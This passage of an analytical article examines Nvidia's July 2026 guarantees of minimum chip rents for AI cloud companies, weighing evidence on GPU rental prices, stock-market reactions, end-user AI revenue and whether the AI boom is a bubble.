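Nvidia could also cause losses on its guarantees by improving its chips. Kress said that Vera Rubin, the newest generation, does 30 times as much work per megawatt as the generation that includes the GB300, which Sharon AI is installing. Nvidia has an interest in making the gap look large, and the gain will vary from task to task. But if Vera Rubin is even five times as efficient for most customers, they will pay far less than today's rents for a GB300 once the newer chips are plentiful. Rents could then fall below the guaranteed minimum even while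 demand for computing was growing. Nvidia would owe AI clouds up to $8 billion a year, but it would also be selling the newer chips.

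## Does the offer point to an AI investment bubble?

Lost chip sales would hurt Nvidia more than its guarantees would, so the bigger question is how likely a slump is. People who expect one often call the AI boom a bubble. That idea combines the claim that companies are building more AI capacity than end users will pay for with the claim that suppliers such as Nvidia hide the shortfall by helping customers buy or rent chips they couldn't otherwise afford. If both were true, we would expect falling chip rents, idle chips and AI companies that live on investors' money instead of sales.

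Rents in late 2026 are much more consistent with a shortage of computing power than with a glut. It is less clear whether end users will pay enough in 2028 or 2030, when Nvidia's promises will matter most.

### Two explanations for the July offer

Jander suggested that Nvidia may be paying to keep demand growing, as the offer could create "a continuing flow of demand for its products". She also suggested that Nvidia had an extra motive, because SemiAnalysis had just reported manufacturing setbacks with one of Nvidia's future server racks. Nvidia replied that its plans hadn't changed.

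Nishball and colleagues at SemiAnalysis think demand is plentiful and only credit is short. They say the main obstacle to growth was data-centre space in 2025, chip production in early 2026, and finance by mid-2026.

Nvidia has mostly behaved like a company with too many buyers. Bill Birmingham of the investment firm Rex Financial, quoted by Gerut, wrote in August that Nvidia had been raising prices by about 15% to cover the cost of memory. A company struggling to sell its chips would normally cut prices. It would also be unlikely to pause deals, as Nvidia reportedly did that month, though Nvidia hasn't confirmed the extent of the pause (Holloway, 2026, *Nvidia Pauses Some Revenue-Sharing Deals With AI Cloud Firms*). But credit support works partly as a discount, so Nvidia could be charging its strongest customers more while making chips cheaper for the weakest.

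A third motive, getting a share of rental income, is compatible with either view, because Nvidia could want that income whether or not it worried about chip sales. Wallstreetcn's *大跌只是表象，英伟达和Meta从两个方向走进了同一个战场* compares Nvidia to a company that used to sell taps and now also wants to charge for the water.

The explanations based on weak demand and scarce credit also overlap. Banks won't lend against one-year contracts because they doubt that customers will still want the chips in year four. Credit is therefore scarce partly because lenders are unsure about future demand, and high rents today don't remove that uncertainty.

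### The stock market on 1 July

Jander wrote that Nvidia's shares "tumbled" on news of the offer. They fell 1.3% that day, while AMD's fell 6.9% and those of the memory maker Micron fell 10.6%, according to the Associated Press' *Most US stocks rise, but drops for tech pull Wall Street lower* (2026). An index of chip companies fell 6.3%, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends choppy session lower as tech shares drop* (2026). If investors had been reacting mainly to Nvidia's offer, its shares should have fallen further than those of companies not involved in it.

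Meta is a more likely cause. Before the market opened, Bloomberg reported that Meta was planning to sell spare computing capacity, according to 券商中国's *凌晨美股突变，芯片全线暴跌，发生了什么？* (2026). Nvidia announced its offer a few hours later. Meta's shares rose 8.8%, while CoreWeave's fell 12 to 14%, depending on the report, and Nebius's fell 17%. The July offer is meant to help neoclouds, so it doesn't easily explain why they did so badly. Meta's plan does, because one of their largest customers was about to compete with them. Wallstreetcn puts Meta's recent contracts at $21 billion with CoreWeave and $27 billion with Nebius.

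Investors had other reasons to sell. Chip shares had risen a lot, and some people thought they were too expensive. *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days* (Constantin, 2026) describes investors moving money from chips into software. The Dow Jones index, which depends less on chipmakers, reached a record in the same week.

Analysts disagreed about what Meta's plan implied. Christina Dwyer, a trader at UBS, said it eased worries about ever-rising spending, but that talk of excess capacity made investors doubt the underlying demand for AI. SemiAnalysis called the panic "erroneous" and predicted that Meta would buy computing faster, with "shockingly high" spending in 2027 (Cao, *AI computing stock panic over Meta cloud rumour 'erroneous', analysts say*, 2026). An analyst at Hana Securities in South Korea also thought the market had overreacted, because Meta would be unlikely to rent out computing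 if it expected few customers (中新经纬, *Meta带崩芯片股，是反应过度吗？*, 2026).

Nvidia's later results support the optimists' view, at least in the short run. Its sales to hyperscalers rose 23% between the July and October quarters. But many of those orders were probably placed before the Meta report, so the increase doesn't show how hyperscalers responded to it.

Some investors worried more about share prices than about chips. 中新经纬 reported that a Bank of America indicator, which runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is an extreme bubble, stood at 0.91 for the chip index. Mark Spiegel, a fund manager at Stanphyl Capital, said that nearly every valuation measure for American shares had reached a record, except the ratio of prices to profits. That exception is less comforting for chipmakers, because their profits come from the spending that critics think is excessive. But shares can be overpriced even if customers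 use every chip, so neither measure shows whether the industry has built too much.

### What the chips rent for

Rental prices are a more direct test. Nvidia's own figures show that the H100's rental price rose from late 2025 to mid-2026. INDmoney, an investment platform, reported that the price of a newer chip, the B200, fell sharply in the weeks before the offer. In the autumn, EconoTimes reported that measures of the H100's rental price disagreed (*H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026) and, six weeks later, that the B200's implied rental price had risen while the B300's had fallen (*B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026).

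| Source | What it measures | Price per chip per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | H100, one-year rental | About $1.70 in October 2025, $2.35 in March 2026 |
| Nvidia | H100, median price without a contract | About $2.00 in October 2025, $2.70 in June 2026 |
| INDmoney | B200 on major cloud platforms | $6.11 on 30 May 2026, $4.22 on 21 June |
| EconoTimes | H100, actual neocloud rentals | $2.74 in mid-October 2026 |
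| EconoTimes | H100, median advertised price | $3.53 in mid-October 2026 |
| EconoTimes | B200, implied price | $9.52 on 28 November 2026, up 4.7% in a week |
| EconoTimes | B300, implied price | $10.85 on 28 November 2026, down 5.7% in a week |

The price levels don't match well. The October advertised price is 29% above what neocloud customers paid, and it comes from only 36 listings. The November price for the B200 is far above the $5.30 to $7.05 that Nvidia quoted in August. An "implied" price is presumably an estimate from other data, so it is safer to rely on its direction than its level.

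Still, the H100 figures broadly support Nvidia's account. At McKinsey's estimated rate of decline, the chip's rental price should have fallen by about 13% over the year to October 2026. Instead, on every measure here, it was higher than the $1.70 to $2.00 of a year earlier, and EconoTimes reported another weekly rise in late November.

The 31% fall in the B200's rental price over three weeks is the sceptics' best evidence, because it came just before Nvidia announced the offer. But it can't have been the reason for the offer, because Sharon AI announced its six-year agreement on 12 June, less than two weeks after the price began falling, and the companies must have begun negotiating earlier. The fall does show how quickly a neocloud's income could drop if it rented its chips by the hour.

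Customers also expect rents to fall. In Nishball and colleagues' figures for the GB300, a customer who signs for six years pays about $4.00 an hour, 41% less than one who signs for a year. That is still about 70% above the average minimum in their example of Nvidia's guarantee. A customer with good credit is willing to pay well above Nvidia's minimum until the early 2030s, which is evidence against an imminent collapse in demand.

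But customers may not be using all the chips they rent. Wallstreetcn reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, acknowledged in late 2025 and again in May 2026 that the company might have bought too much computing capacity. In May he was considering selling some of it but expected Meta to need it later, according to 券商中国. Meanwhile, Meta was signing contracts to rent more. It is reasonable to reserve capacity early in a shortage, but a neocloud whose customers do so will look fully sold even if some of its machines are barely used. If those customers later decide they have too much capacity, they can sublet it, and rents could fall even if no one installs new chips.

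### How financial support can raise rents

The support itself could also cause high rents. Suppose neoclouds have 100,000 chips to rent. Companies that pay from their own revenue would rent all of them at $2 an hour each, but only 80,000 at $4. If start-ups funded by investors will pay $4 for the other 20,000, the neoclouds can rent out every chip at $4 instead of $2, even though the start-ups take only a fifth of them.

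If the investors stop paying, the neoclouds will have to cut their rent back to $2 to fill their machines. That is below the $2.33 average minimum in Sharon AI's agreement, so Nvidia would have to start paying for capacity under a similar contract. A lender who had treated the $4 rent as proof of demand would have missed that half of it depended on the investors' money.

Nvidia adds to this kind of demand by investing in AI labs that rent chips and by renting chips itself. But it is a fairly small part of the total. Its share purchases in the six months to July came to about a tenth of what venture capitalists put into AI companies over roughly the same period, by Kress's figure. If investors' money is holding up rents, most of it comes from people other than Nvidia. That weakens the claim that supplier support is hiding a glut, but not the claim that end users aren't paying enough.

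The July offer can't have done much to chip rents in 2026, because the first chips it covers weren't running yet. Once they are running, they will add supply and push rents down at first. In a slump, the offer could instead keep rents up, because a cloud that collects Nvidia's minimum for idle chips has little reason to rent them out for less. Advertised rents might then stay near the minimum even after the price customers were willing to pay had fallen well below it.

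### What end users pay

Hyperscalers' spending gives an idea of how much revenue AI needs. Kress expected the five largest to invest nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027, according to I/O Fund, an investment research site. Analysts' average forecast for 2027 was about $200 billion lower. If we spread Kress's figures for both years over six years, the companies need about $350 billion a year to recover their spending, before paying for power and staff or making any profit. AI needs to bring in somewhat less than that, because buildings last longer than six years and some of the money goes to ordinary cloud services and advertising.

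Kress also said that cloud companies have more than $2 trillion of signed contracts they haven't yet fulfilled. That would cover the $350 billion a year for almost six years. But the cloud companies will collect that money only if their customers can pay, and some of the largest contracts are with AI labs that will need to raise more money to do so.

Her evidence about customers outside the AI industry is weaker. It includes her count of nearly 20 AI companies with annualized revenue above $1 billion. Fortune adds that software for particular industries was growing fastest, which is encouraging because such software usually has to be useful to businesses that could do without it. But the count establishes only about $20 billion of annualized revenue in total, because it doesn't show how far each company exceeds $1 billion, and the largest may earn many times that amount.

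Sales of AI models are more recent evidence, though one month is a short time. Developers usually pay for models by the token, a small piece of text. Between October and November 2026, paid use rose 79% but the average price fell 39%, so spending rose only 8%, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). Spending had risen 40% in October.

Both sides can use these numbers. Growth of 40% a month couldn't have lasted, since it would multiply spending more than 50 times in a year. Growth of 8% a month would still multiply it by about two and a half, faster than Nvidia expects its own sales to grow. The fall in price is more worrying because, if each token took as much computing in November as in October, AI companies needed 79% more computing to earn 8% more. EconoTimes also reported that chip rents rose that month, which would have raised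 their costs further.

Whether the growth in use points to a bubble depends on why tokens became cheaper. If better software and newer chips cut the cost of producing them by 39%, AI companies lost nothing and gained customers. If the companies cut prices to take business from each other, their investors paid the difference, and the extra use is weak evidence that customers would pay the full cost. Both probably contributed to the lower prices.

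AI use may continue to grow quickly. Huang said in August that an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, uses 15 to 100 times as much computing as a person using AI. He imagined Nvidia's roughly 40,000 employees working alongside as many as four million agents. But a company will only keep paying for that much computing if the agents' work is worth more than they cost. Birmingham wrote that the return customers get from AI was "still unknown", and thought it risky for Nvidia to raise prices before anyone could measure that return.

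### Nvidia's growth forecast

In August 2026 Nvidia forecast that its revenue would grow 70% in fiscal 2028, when analysts had expected about 44%. It had never given a forecast a year ahead before. Kerravala (2026) reports in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that the company raised the forecast to roughly 75% in November.

Huang said that demand was "much greater than 70%" and that supply was the limit. If so, Nvidia could sell its chips in fiscal 2028 without the July offer, which is probably the best argument against the idea that it must pay for its growth. Huang's remark also seems to conflict with Nvidia's statement that its support leads AI clouds to install "incremental" equipment. Both can be true if the offer changes who gets the chips now and adds to sales only after the shortage ends.

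However, the forecast isn't independent evidence of demand. If we remove the quarter of forecast sales that Nvidia expects from AI labs it supports, but leave this year's revenue unchanged, Nvidia would still grow by about 30%. This calculation overstates the effect of Nvidia's support, since some of the labs would buy chips without it. The support could therefore account for more than half of the growth, but not all of it.

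A supplier can also misjudge demand from its customers' orders. When chips are scarce, a buyer may order more than it needs, or order the same capacity from two clouds and plan to cancel one. Buyers cancel these extra orders as soon as supply improves. Lucent, too, was expanding production shortly before its sales collapsed. If customers have paid deposits or signed firm orders, Nvidia is better protected than a supplier that relies on informal forecasts, but its growth figure doesn't show how many customers have done so.

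### Investors and official warnings in the autumn

Investors became much more cautious about neoclouds in October, even though chip rents were higher than a year earlier. Shares in the neoclouds CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN fell 15 to 20% in a week, according to *Nvidia's $170 Billion Neocloud Safety Net* (Parekh, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Information. Firmus and Lambda pulled or postponed their stock market listings. In *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose*, The Information asked how many young AI clouds the market, and Nvidia, could support.

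Firmus is an example of expectations getting far ahead of what had been built. By October it reportedly hoped to sell $5 billion of shares in a listing that would value it at $30 billion, more than five times its valuation in June, although its Indonesian campus hadn't opened. After it withdrew the listing, it tried to raise at least $2 billion privately, and Nvidia was in talks to invest hundreds of millions of dollars.

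That investment, if it goes ahead, would fit the bubble critics' account better than anything in the July offer. In July Nvidia was lending its credit to companies whose shares other investors were eager to buy, whereas in October it was considering putting in cash after those investors had balked. Still, most of the $2 billion would have to come from others, and a badly timed listing doesn't prove that Firmus's chips will stand idle. CoreWeave's chief executive privately blamed younger neoclouds such as Firmus for harming the sector's reputation, Parekh reports. Several of them could fail while demand for computing kept growing, as long as stronger companies took over their machines.

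Nvidia had also begun offering credit support for shorter periods in exchange for a smaller share of the rent. This would expose Nvidia to a fall in demand for fewer years, but lenders would have to take on the risk in the later years, which worry them most.

The Federal Reserve review that Lichtenberg described is based on what seven companies have promised to pay for AI, so it helps show how much damage a slump could do, but not how likely one is. S&P's warning about relying on a financially weak tenant concerned a single project, CoreWeave's data centre in Virginia. A guarantee from Nvidia would make such a project safer for lenders because a stronger company would also be promising to pay, but the tenant would still need to find customers to afford the rent.
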